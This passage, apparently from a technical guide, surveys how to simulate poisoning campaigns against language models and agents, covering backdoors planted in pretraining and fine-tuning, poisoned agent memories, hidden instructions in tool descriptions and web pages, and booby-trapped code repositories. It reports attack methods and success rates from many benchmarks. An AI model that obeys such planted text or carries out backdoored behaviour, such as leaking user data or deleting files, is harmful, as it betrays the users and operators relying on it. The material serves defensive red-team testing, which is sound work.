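Fine-tuning a finished model is the right method when the simulated attacker trains and publishes a model, as in the experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues. It takes little enough compute to repeat with many seeds, which turned out to be essential. With one combination of clean and poisoned examples, four runs with different seeds ended with nearly the same training loss, a measure of how well a model fits its data, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

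Fine-tuning is much weaker as a substitute for poisoned pretraining. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that safety training didn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues planted their attack on refusals during pretraining, and it did not survive safety training. The models and behaviours also differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that fine-tuning exaggerates persistence, but a team shouldn't assume that the two methods produce the same results.

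Sharing a training run between experiments avoids this problem, because the poison enters during real pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens while running several experiments at once, including ones on poisoning, memorisation and watermarks. The researchers also tested whether the experiments influenced one another. This is particularly important for poisoning, since two backdoors with similar triggers could interfere with each other.

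A developer can also put harmless poison in a model it plans to release. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes adding each of 50 artificial conversations to the pretraining data twice. The conversations taught harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and the developers published them so that others could look for the effects. This method tests poison at full scale and in a real post-training process. But a developer can rarely afford a second full run without the poison, so if the behaviour is missing from the finished model, nobody can be sure whether post-training removed it or the model never learned it. Testing the base model can help if a base model can show the behaviour.

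## Simulating attacks on a deployed system's documents, memory and tools

The second half of the Eastmere campaign, in which the assistant reads a planted page and saves a note about tea, needs no training run, so a team can replay it often with little compute. Finding out why an attempt failed is harder. If the assistant never mentions tea, it may have missed the page, declined to save the note, failed to look the note up later, or read the note and ignored it. Each of these would point to a different defence.

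### Building the environment

Much of this work starts from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives agents simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that reuses its environments. Each environment has a state and a set of tools. The state is everything that can change, such as the emails in an inbox or the balance of an account, and the agent can read or change it only by calling a tool. Because the state is ordinary data, a tester can save it, compare it before and after a task, and restore it for the next run.

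The travel company would add a booking system and the assistant's notes to its simulated web and email. The team would then write ordinary tasks, such as changing a reservation, and a program that checks whether the agent completed each one. The team should run every task without poison first, because if the agent usually fails a task anyway, they can't tell whether poison interfered.

One task can also break a later one when the agent does several in a row. For example, one of the office tasks asks the agent to delete the largest file on a drive, and a later task may need that file. *MemoryDojo*, which strings AgentDojo's tasks into long series, therefore replayed every ordered pair of tasks within a domain and then each complete series.

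The simplest way to insert the poison is to append it once to one tool result and change nothing else. The clean control has harmless text of the same length in the same place. A real attacker might plant several pages, but a single insertion lets the team trace every later effect to one source.

After each session, separate checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, because it can do both. A program can check some goals, for example by searching the record of tool calls for a payment to a particular account. For goals that a program can't check, *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge. People who checked a sample of the model's decisions agreed with more than 98% of them.

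To test memory poisoning, the team has to end the first session completely. If any of the old conversation carried over, the team would be measuring ordinary prompt injection and reporting it as memory poisoning. Xie and colleagues discarded the conversation, kept the agent's saved notes and files, and opened a new session with an innocent request.

### Early attacks on stored knowledge

Researchers first studied this kind of poisoning in fixed document collections. PoisonedRAG, an early attack, corrupts the document store that a language model searches to answer questions. AgentPoison (2024) applied the idea to agents' memories and knowledge bases, but Xie and colleagues point out that it assumes the attacker can edit these directly.

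Assuming that the attacker can write directly to memory suits a test of a dishonest employee. An outsider must first get the agent to save the poison, which often fails. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* leaves the saving to the agent, and the share of attacks that got poison into memory ranged from 8% to 85%, depending on the agent and the kind of attack. A test that wrote the poison directly into memory would have treated this step as successful in every attack.

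### One poisoned result in a series of tasks

*MemoryDojo* follows poison for longer than most benchmarks. It contains 155 series of tasks, which the researchers call trajectories, with one task in each session:

- 93 series stay within one of AgentDojo's four domains and have 3 to 35 sessions.
- 31 series mix all four domains and have 5 to 60 sessions.
- 31 series repeat the mixed ones, but the agent's memory already holds an average of 48 harmless conversations when the first task begins.

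Every session starts with an empty context. The memory system searches for entries relevant to the user's request and gives them to the agent. After the agent does the task, the memory system processes a record of the session. The researchers leave the retrieved memories out of that record. Otherwise, each session would save them again, and the poison would appear to spread only because the test setup was copying it.

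The benchmark compares five open-source memory systems, which store the same session in very different forms. A-MEM keeps a note on each session and links it to related notes. Graphiti breaks sessions into a network of facts and returns only the facts. Letta has searchable archives and a short core memory that the agent always sees. Mem0 uses a language model to extract separate facts. Memora also extracts facts, but can return the original session along with them. In the main experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna did both the tasks and the memory processing.

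The researchers tried two versions of the poison. For the optimised version, a stronger model rewrote the text over several rounds, using feedback from a separate practice environment with different tasks and tool names. This separation is worth copying, because an attacker who practises on the test itself may produce poison that works only on that test.

### Measuring each step

The benchmark's measures follow the poison from the first session to the last:

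| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Writing | Runs in which memory contains poison after the poisoned session, divided by all runs |
| Retrieval | Later sessions in which the agent receives poison from memory, divided by all later sessions |
| Persistence only | Share of those retrievals in which all the poison came from entries written in the poisoned session |
| Propagation only | Share of those retrievals in which all the poison came from entries that the system created or rewrote afterwards |
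| Both | Share of those retrievals in which the agent received both kinds of entry |
| Success given retrieval | Share of sessions with retrieved poison in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Later-task success | Later sessions in which the agent carries out the goal, divided by all later sessions |
| Runs affected | Runs with at least one such session, divided by all runs |

Persistence here refers only to the original entries, not to how well an attack survives a later event. The figure for writing poison to memory is generous because the language model that judges whether memory contains the poison counts reworded and partial copies as well as exact ones.

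Three of the measures are linked by multiplication:

later-task success = retrieval × success given retrieval

For A-MEM with unoptimised poison, 89.84% × 23.39% is about 21%. The formula is exact only if the attack never succeeds in a session in which the agent retrieves no poison, and the published figures fit it to within rounding. A team should still count successes in such sessions separately, because they would suggest another cause. For example, an agent might recommend the attacker's hotel because it was the best one available.

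These are the results for unoptimised poison in the single-domain series:

| Memory system | Writing | Retrieval | Success given retrieval | Later-task success | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
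| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Poisoning attacks succeed in later tasks at almost the same rate against Graphiti and Mem0, but for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always saved the poison but seldom returned it to the agent. When it did, the agent obeyed about as often as with A-MEM, Letta or Memora. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word but left it out of the facts it gave the agent. Mem0 often failed to save the poison, perhaps because its extraction step discarded the instruction. A change that made Graphiti's search more thorough could therefore make it as easy to poison as A-MEM, and a test that reported only the final success rate would not reveal this risk.

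The last two columns also measure different kinds of harm. Poison affected 45.7% of A-MEM's runs but only 21.0% of its later tasks, so its effects were intermittent. Letta's two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that once poison affected a run, it affected most of the remaining tasks.

Optimising the poison raised the attack's success rate on later tasks for all five systems. Letta's rate tripled to 46.3%, mostly because the agent followed the poison's instructions in 64.1% of the cases where it received them, up from 23.6%. The poison also spread more. With A-MEM, the share of retrievals that included entries created or rewritten after the poisoned session rose from 40% to 63%. When an agent follows the poison's instructions, the memory system may save the record of what it did as a new entry, which would remain even if the original note were deleted.

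A test limited to one session could have missed much of the attack's effect. With optimised poison and Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 4.3% of the sessions where it first encountered the poison, but in 9.3% of later sessions. By the end, 30.1% of runs had been affected.

### Empty memories and full ones

The *MemoryDojo* experiments with mixed tasks and old conversations changed the results far more than a tester might expect. The table gives later-task success:

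| Memory system | One domain | Mixed domains | Mixed domains, after old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The first column shows results for optimised poison, and the other two appear to as well. On mixed-series tasks in the poison's own domain, Letta's success given retrieval was 65.9%, close to its optimised rate of 64.1% and far above its unoptimised rate.

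Letta went from the most vulnerable system to the only one with no successful attacks, and both the change in tasks and the old conversations contributed. Mixing the domains lowered its rate of successful attacks from 46.3% to 14.3% (middle column), and adding the old conversations to the same series of tasks lowered it to zero.

Most of the first drop comes from counting tasks outside the poison's own domain, which made up about three quarters of the later tasks in the mixed series. The attack's success rate against Letta was still 38.1% on tasks within the domain, compared with 6.4% on the rest. An instruction about bank transfers has little to do with a request to rent a car, so the agent usually ignored it. The mixed series were also longer, averaging 22 sessions instead of 9, but the success rate against Letta stayed near 15% however many sessions had passed.

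The second drop has a different explanation. With the old conversations in memory, Letta retrieved poison in 7.9% of later sessions, down from 55.7%. The agent still received some poison in about 200 sessions, but obeyed it in none of them. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material. Another experiment supports this. When they stayed within one domain but inserted the poison halfway through the series, the attack's later-task success against Letta was only 6.7%. For Mem0, the same delay raised the rate slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

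A well-used copy of Letta could still be vulnerable despite the zero result. The 124 runs came from only 31 different histories, each used with four attacker goals. If only the histories count as independent trials, that result is compatible with poison affecting up to about 9% of runs. The 46.3% still applies to a new customer's assistant, which starts with an empty memory.

A team should therefore test memories of several sizes, insert the poison both early and late, and include tasks unrelated to the attacker's goal. It also has to test the combination of model and memory system it plans to use. When the researchers replaced Luna with GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the poison in every later session of the single-domain series, yet the attack succeeded in only 15.1% of them.

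With old conversations in memory, Memora's later-task success was only 5.3%, but poison affected 45.2% of its runs at least once. An attacker who wants a bank transfer may need to affect a run only once.

### What the attacker wants the agent to do

An agent reads some memories in every session and others only if it searches for them. Xie and colleagues tested poisoning of both kinds on five models, in 486 cases covering online shopping, travel and finance. Poisoned memories that the agent always read reached every later session, while those it had to look up reached only about half, mostly because the agent never ran a search.

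Across all cases, the agents saved the poison 77.4% of the time. Saved poison reached the later session 86.3% of the time, and when it did, the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives about 43%, slightly more than the measured overall rate of 41.9%, because a product of averages generally differs from an average of products. The multiplication is valid within a single model and setting.

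The separate rates are useful because models with similar overall rates can behave differently at each stage. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved only 37.0% of the poison but obeyed it every time it came back. Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3% and obeyed 39.6% of what came back. Their overall rates were fairly close, at 34.6% and 28.4%. A filter on what enters memory would add little where GLM-5.1 already refuses to save the poison, but any poison the filter missed would be dangerous.

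The attacker's goal mattered even more than the model. Attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change an action and 6.8% for those meant to change how the agent chose between options. The most common reason this last kind failed was that the agent kept to its existing criteria. By that measure, the prankster could fairly easily get an assistant to repeat that Eastmere is famous for its tea, but would find it much harder to make the assistant buy that tea for a customer who had asked for the cheapest one. A team that tests only one of these goals shouldn't apply the result to the other.

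### False data without hidden instructions

Poison can also work without telling the agent to do anything. The altered datasets that Gyevnár and colleagues planted for research agents came with misleading descriptions but no hidden instructions. They covered five topics:

- immigration and birth rates in Europe
- discrimination in hiring
- traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars compared with human drivers
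- people's motivation after using generative AI

For each topic, the researchers made one version of the data that contradicted a finding in the original and another that exaggerated it. They tested the agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), Codex (GPT-5.5) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) with three prompts, which ranged from a single neutral sentence to detailed instructions for a critical analysis. They ran each of the resulting 90 conditions five times. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the prompts independently, so the prompts couldn't steer the agents towards the poison.

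The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of the 450 runs. In 49.6% of all runs, the false findings reached the final report with no caveat and no sign that the agent had noticed a problem, which means the attack succeeded completely in about 59% of the runs with a download. In another 9.8% of all runs, the false findings reached the report with a caveat or a partial detection.

Agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). In 23 of those, they attributed the oddities to a mistake in method or reporting, and in the other four, they recognised deliberate poisoning. Some agents made the poisoned data look more credible than its own description did. One claimed that the researchers behind the false dataset had registered their study in advance, and others doubted the genuine dataset while accepting the altered one.

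| Agent | False findings reported without caveats | Manipulation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The most critical prompt reduced the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion from 61.3% to 26.7%. With that prompt, agents downloaded the poisoned dataset less often and more often dropped it as unsuitable for the question. They did not clearly get better at spotting bad data, since the detection rate was 3.3% with the neutral prompt and 6.0% with the critical one, a difference small enough to be chance. An attacker who knew what kind of data a critical researcher wants might be able to undo much of the improvement.

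Every condition included poison, so the study can't show what the agents would have concluded from genuine data alone. It partly makes up for this by testing attacks in opposite directions. Attacks that exaggerated a finding succeeded at least partly in 58.2% of runs, and those that contradicted it in 60.4%. If the agents had just been repeating what they already believed, one direction should have succeeded much more often than the other.

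Success also varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for motivation. The researchers suggest that agents are easier to mislead about new or disputed questions, on which they have learned less. But the prompts for self-driving cars warned about differences in how accidents are reported, so the topic may not be the only reason for the difference in success. To test whether familiarity protects an agent, a team would have to use equally sceptical prompts for every topic.

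### What other benchmarks vary

A benchmark can explain a difference only if it varies the thing responsible and keeps the rest the same. *MemoryDojo* varies the memory system. Four others that deal with poisoned memories or tools make different choices:

| Benchmark | What it varies | What it mostly holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB | Five kinds of attack, six models and 28 environments | The memory system |
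| MPBench | Six kinds of memory attack, two agents and seven kinds of task | The model |
| MemPoison | How harmless-looking entries become harmful later | The memory system |
| MCPTox | The tools, taken from 45 real servers | The place where the poison enters |

AgentLAB, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, lets the attacker respond to what the agent does. In one comparison, a single injected message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.1% of cases, while an attacker who could spread the injection over up to five steps and adjust it along the way succeeded in 21.5%. A test with one fixed insertion is easier to interpret, but it can greatly underestimate how often a patient attacker would succeed.

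Claude 4.5 resisted both of those attacks every time, but AgentLAB's memory attacks succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. A model's record against ordinary prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists memory attacks. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but a team can repeat the comparison on the model it uses.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* presents MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and uses it to test two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same underlying model. On average, OpenClaw saved the poison to memory in 34.3% of cases and HERMES in 66.7%. Once saved, the poison changed OpenClaw's later behaviour 17.4% of the time and HERMES's 64.7% of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

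Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the two agents are built. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. HERMES's design choices were presumably meant to help it remember more, but they also made it easier to poison.

The metrics' names can easily mislead readers who compare these figures with MemoryDojo's. In MPBench, "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the agent saves the poison, and "retrieval success rate" is the share of saved poison that changes the agent's later behaviour. MemoryDojo's retrieval rate includes any poison that is retrieved, even if the agent ignores it. For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench gives the agent the poisoned text in a block labelled as external data, so those cases don't test whether the agent would have found and opened the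 message or page.

*MemPoison* (2026) studies memory poisoning that can't be detected from any single entry. According to *MemoryDojo*'s summary of the results, filters that check entries as the agent saves them let through records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved several together or when a later event triggered them. For example, a tester who checks each note separately would pass one saying that Eastmere's shops accept orders by email and another saying that the customer likes local products.

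*MCPTox* (2025) puts the poison in a tool's description. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which each tool comes with a description of what it does. The agent reads these descriptions when choosing a tool, so an instruction hidden in one can influence it before any tool has run. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks put poison in what a tool returns, and a defence that checks only those results would miss a poisoned description. MCPTox tests tools from real servers because its designers consider the threat a property of the whole ecosystem, which a few invented tools can't represent.

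If the travel company has settled on a model and is choosing a memory system, MemoryDojo's design is the one to copy. If it has already chosen its agent and wants to know which kinds of attack work, MPBench is closer to what it needs. If it plans to let customers connect their own tools, it has to test the tools' descriptions as well as their results.

### Poisoned code repositories

Coding agents read whole software projects, run their programs and edit their files, so an attacker can hide harmful code in a project and wait for an agent to run it during an ordinary job. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four commercial harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Attacks that installed a hidden way into the software succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four. Attempts to steal data or destroy files succeeded between 41% and 85% of the time.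 Averaged over the four kinds of harm, attacks succeeded 75% of the time with DeepSeek's harness, 74% with OpenClaw and 65% with Claude Code.

These are success rates over repeated attempts. The attacker could revise a failed attack, and needed about eight tries per project on average to steal data or destroy files, and five to install the hidden way in. When the researchers placed the harmful code at random and tried only once against DeepSeek's harness, data theft succeeded in 2.9% of projects and file destruction in none. An organisation that tested its agent with one hastily poisoned project could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

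The researchers scored each attack by checking whether the harmful code had taken effect, so they didn't need a language model as a judge. They collected 384 poisoned projects into a benchmark and ran each one on harnesses it hadn't been designed for. Data-theft attacks developed against Claude Code worked on the other three harnesses 78.6% of the time, while those developed against other harnesses worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. A team that can develop attacks against only one agent may therefore learn more by choosing the most resistant one.

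The benchmark contains only projects on which the attack had already worked against at least one agent. It is good for comparing agents or checking whether an update has closed a known gap, but the 78.6% is not the chance that an attack through a newly poisoned project would succeed. To estimate that, a team would have to include the failed attacks.

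## Joining training and deployment in one simulated campaign

Testing the two halves of the Eastmere campaign separately can miss how they affect each other. A model trained on the prankster's pages may behave differently once it can search the web, and an assistant that already associates Eastmere with tea may be more likely to save a note about it. The team has to run both halves as one campaign to measure these effects.

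### Handing one stage's output to the next

Each stage should start from what the previous one produced. The model trains on the 36 pages that survived the filters, and the team puts it into the travel assistant, however weak its backdoor is. Substituting a stronger backdoor would produce more visible effects in the later stages, but the result would describe a more capable attacker. The team should also save a copy at every handover so it can restart from there without repeating the training.

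*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each stage of memory poisoning works on the transformed output of the one before. Earlier attackers tuned their poison for one stage at a time. The paper's method, PipePoison, instead runs the whole sequence on local copies and focuses on whichever stage is currently blocking the attack. A red team should be able to do the same, as long as it rehearses only on systems an outsider could build.

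All the stages also need to share one simulated clock. A page published in month 7 can't appear in a crawl from month 2, and the assistant's search index should contain only pages that exist on the simulated date. Some parts of the system outlast others. If the company replaces its model in month 10, the old weights go out of use but customers' notes remain, so a note saved in month 8 can influence a model that never trained on the prankster's pages.

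The team also records what each side could know at each step:

| Month | Event | What the prankster can know | What the defenders can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The prankster publishes 300 pages | The text and addresses of the pages | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The crawler collects pages and 36 survive | Which pages the crawler visited | Which pages the filters kept |
| 6 | The company releases the model | The assistant's public answers about Eastmere | The training data and ordinary test results |
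| 7 | The prankster publishes a page for assistants | Whether anyone has visited it | Nothing until the assistant finds it |
| 8 | The assistant saves a note | That something read the page | The search log and the note's history |

The red team knows that 36 pages survived, but the prankster doesn't, so the red team can't use that number to plan month 7. But the prankster can question the public assistant in month 6 and skip the extra page if it already mentions the tea. The simulation must also reflect what the defenders do, so if the blue team deletes the page in month 7, the simulation must continue without it.

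### Letting deployment data back into training

To simulate retraining, the team gathers the assistant's conversations, notes and retrieved documents from a simulated period and applies the company's own rules for selecting training data. The team then fine-tunes the next version of the assistant on the selected data and deploys that version in the same environment.

The main thing to measure is whether the poison grows or fades from one round to the next. If the assistant recommends the tea in 40 of 10,000 conversations and the retrained version does so in 60 of the next 10,000, the growth factor is 1.5. At that rate, four rounds of retraining would raise the count from 40 to about 200, whereas a factor of 0.5 would reduce it to two or three. A parallel loop that starts with a harmless page shows how much of the change comes from retraining itself.

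The factor may change, because a model's response to poison can be far from proportional. In one experiment with a tool-using agent, 80 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 1.0% and 100 gave 97.1%. A loop that looks harmless for several rounds could therefore suddenly become harmful.

### Three ways to poison an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, where they studied three kinds of attacker. A data supplier contributes poisoned examples for fine-tuning. A model supplier publishes a model with a backdoor, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. An environment attacker controls a website or tool that another agent uses while collecting training examples, but can't directly change the data or the model.

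In the main experiments, the attacker wanted the trained agent to finish its task but also send the user's information to an outside server. The researchers tested this on two benchmarks: τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. They counted an attack as successful when the agent sent data to the attacker's address, and separately measured how often it completed the user's task.

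| Attacker | Benchmark and model | Poisoned examples | Attack success | Task success before fine-tuning | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 99.7% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Data supplier | WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 100% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Environment attacker | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| Environment attacker | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

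A developer who compared each agent with its starting model would see only an improvement. The better comparison is with an agent fine-tuned on clean examples, which completed 41.7% of the τ-Bench tasks. The data supplier's poison may have lowered the completion rate by about six percentage points, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. The published margins of error match what 345 test tasks would give for a single trained model, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

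The data supplier needed few poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, and attack success rose sharply between 80 and 100. On WebArena, attack success was 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples out of 45,000, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

Other conditions made the attack weaker or easier to notice. When the trigger was random-looking text instead of ordinary prose, attack success at a 5% poison rate fell from 98.2% to 8.4%. When the goal was to send the agent to another website, the attack worked 69% of the time but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would probably notice.

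The setting in which the trigger appears can matter as much as the training. The researchers poisoned agents with retail examples and tested them on airline tasks. At a 5% poison rate, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 99.7% on retail tasks to 82.1% on airline tasks, and in a 3-billion-parameter model it fell from 47.0% to 1.0%. A team that tested the smaller model only on retail tasks would greatly overestimate the risk to an airline.

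To represent the model supplier, Boisvert and colleagues started with a heavily poisoned model and fine-tuned it on clean data. Half of the model's original training examples were poisoned for τ-Bench, and a quarter for WebArena. Such high rates are realistic because the attacker does the original training. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and it stayed at 100% on WebArena even when the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data. A more forceful clean-up might work better, because the main τ-Bench clean-up used a tenth of the poisoned training's learning rate and fewer passes through the data. Attack success also stayed at 100% after clean-up with a lighter method that updates only a small set of added weights, run at the higher learning rate.

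Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers took the agent trained on 5% poisoned data and rewarded it for completing 200 clean retail tasks. After three passes through the tasks, its task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, and the reward depended only on completing them, so nothing discouraged the hidden behaviour.

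### An environment that teaches the next agent

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often let a capable teacher agent use websites and tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper student on the recordings. The environment attacker can exploit this practice without access to the training set. If the attacker uses a web page to trick the teacher into a harmful action, the student can learn that action from the recording.

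On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool whose replies contained a hidden instruction, and 200 of the 4,000 examples in the teacher's recordings were poisoned. On WebArena, the instruction was in the code of web pages, and a poisoned recording had to pass two checks before training. One language model wrote a goal that would explain the teacher's actions. Another scored whether the recording made sense given that goal, and the pipeline kept only recordings with high scores. Even so, 1,242 of the 54,000 examples in the finished dataset were poisoned.

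The student then obeyed the same instruction in almost every test. Because the instruction is an indirect prompt injection, it might have worked on the student anyway, so Boisvert and colleagues also tried it before fine-tuning. It succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% after fine-tuning. Training on the poisoned recordings had apparently made the injection much more reliable.

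The experiment did not include a student fine-tuned on clean recordings as a control. Before fine-tuning, the WebArena student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so it may have failed to carry out the attacker's instruction because it could rarely complete any task. Clean training might have raised both its task completion rate and the rate at which it carried out the instruction. A team that repeats the experiment should give the clean student the same injection and also test a short, harmless-looking trigger without the instruction. Only the second test would show whether the environment had planted a backdoor in the usual sense.

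This is the link the Eastmere campaign needs between deployment and training. If the travel company's assistant reads the prankster's page and recommends the tea, and the company trains its next assistant on that conversation, the customer-facing assistant plays the teacher's role. But the experiment covers only one round. To complete the loop, the student would have to work in the same environment and produce recordings for training a third agent.

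### Effects that carry over inside a running agent

Poison can also spread between the parts of an agent during a single task. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. The agent adds its plan, the information it retrieves from memory and the tool's output to the text it reads at the next step. A poisoned memory can therefore change the next plan, and a false tool result can change what the agent looks up.

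Their framework replaces one of these parts with an attacked version, leaves the others alone and records every step. They ran seven published attacks on four kinds of agent:

- a question-answering agent, with wrong answers as the attacker's goal
- a coding agent, with destructive actions such as deleting a database
- a shopping agent on the web, with buying the wrong item
- a driving agent, with unsafe actions such as a sudden stop

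Attacks often succeeded without much harm to ordinary performance. One memory attack on a coding agent that used GPT-4o mini succeeded in 98.0% of cases, while task accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.7%.

The driving agent provides the best evidence that small effects build up. A planning attack succeeded 92–98% of the time in driving with five open models, but only 12–22% of the time in coding and question answering. Feng and colleagues explain that each driving action changes the situation the agent faces next, so errors accumulate. The attacker's goals also differed between tasks, and a sudden stop may be easier to cause than a particular wrong answer.

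For GPT models, the abstract gives persistence rates of 43.6% for attacks on planning, 78.0% for attacks on memory and 60.3% for attacks on tools. These rates are average attack success rates, and averaging the published results for individual attacks gives exactly the same numbers. They show that an attack on one part often affected the agent's final behaviour, but not how many steps the poison lasted or which parts it passed through. They also exclude the web agent, on which no attack against GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time. The memory figure is for tests in which 20% of the stored material was poison. At 10%, the rate was 53.1%.

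A team could measure carry-over directly from the framework's step-by-step records. For each run with a poisoned memory, it would check whether the next plan contained the attacker's idea, whether the tool call followed that plan, and whether the idea was still present several steps later. The team could then repeat the run from the same point with a clean plan to see whether the poisoned plan was necessary for the attack or the agent would have acted on the memory anyway.

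### What the existing frameworks join

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attacker who is active in both training and deployment. The attacker first fine-tunes a backdoor into an agent. When the trigger appears, the agent looks up stored information about the user and sends it out disguised as a search. The attacker's replies to the search then steer the conversation so that more information leaks over several turns. This combines a trained backdoor with poisoned retrieval, though the attacker controls the agent's fine-tuning from the start.

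The table shows which parts of a campaign each framework reproduces:

| Framework | Delivery to training data | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Web comments through crawling and filtering | A separate test with chosen amounts of poison | None |
| Souly and colleagues | None | Poisoned pretraining or fine-tuning | None |
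| Hu and colleagues | None | Poisoned pretraining, then clean post-training | An agent that meets the trigger |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | None | Several post-training stages | None |
| TrojAI | None | Backdoored models for testing detectors | None |
| Boisvert and colleagues | A teacher agent in a poisoned environment | Poisoned fine-tuning | An agent that meets the trigger or injection |
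| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | None | Poisoned fine-tuning | Memory access and attacker-controlled retrieval |
| AgentPoison | None | None | Poisoned memory or documents |
| *MemoryDojo* | None | None | One poisoned tool result over many sessions |
| MPBench | None | None | Poison that an agent saves and later uses |
| Feng and colleagues | None | None | Planning, memory or tools during a task |

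No row contains the whole Eastmere campaign, in which an outsider's pages pass through a data pipeline into a model and the same outsider later plants a page for the finished assistant to read. A team can assemble most of it by connecting the comment study's filtering to Hu and colleagues' training sequence, and then to *MemoryDojo*'s sessions, with each part's output used as the next part's input. Retraining would also need the collection step from Boisvert and colleagues.

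### Multiplying the stages

A team that can't afford many complete campaigns can estimate the chance of success from its stages. For three stages, the formula is:

P(campaign succeeds) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2)

The formula is exact only if the team measures each rate on cases that passed the earlier stages. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that, under AgentPoison, the agent retrieved the poison in 81.2% of cases and the whole attack succeeded in 62.6%. If every success required retrieval, the agent acted on the poison in about 77% of the cases where it retrieved it. A tester who measured this rate by giving the agent the poison directly might get a different figure, because the poison that search finds may not be typical.

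Testing two filters separately doesn't show how many poisoned pages would get past both. Suppose each filter lets through 10% of poisoned pages. If their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If both filters look for the same features, every page that passes one may also pass the other, and 10% get through. If each filter catches every page the other misses, none get through.

A stage must also count as passed when its output moves on to the next stage, even if no effect is visible, because some of Hu and colleagues' backdoors barely showed until after supervised fine-tuning.

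Researchers sometimes combine results from separate experiments instead of running the stages together. Boisvert and colleagues found that the best of four filters caught 69.3% of the WebArena poison from the environment attack, which would leave about 380 examples. They argue that this is still dangerous, because 225 examples had been enough for some effect. But they got the 225 figure from the data-supplier experiment, which used a different trigger, and they didn't train a student on the examples the filter missed. The argument is plausible, and testing a similar one on τ-Bench would take a few dozen GPU-hours.

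The comment study also connected its stages without running them together, by borrowing Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents. In a separate experiment, its researchers trained models on set amounts of comment-like poison that favoured one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two studies tested different behaviours in different ways, so neither provides a survival rate that a team could use for another kind of poison.

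### The same averages with different risks

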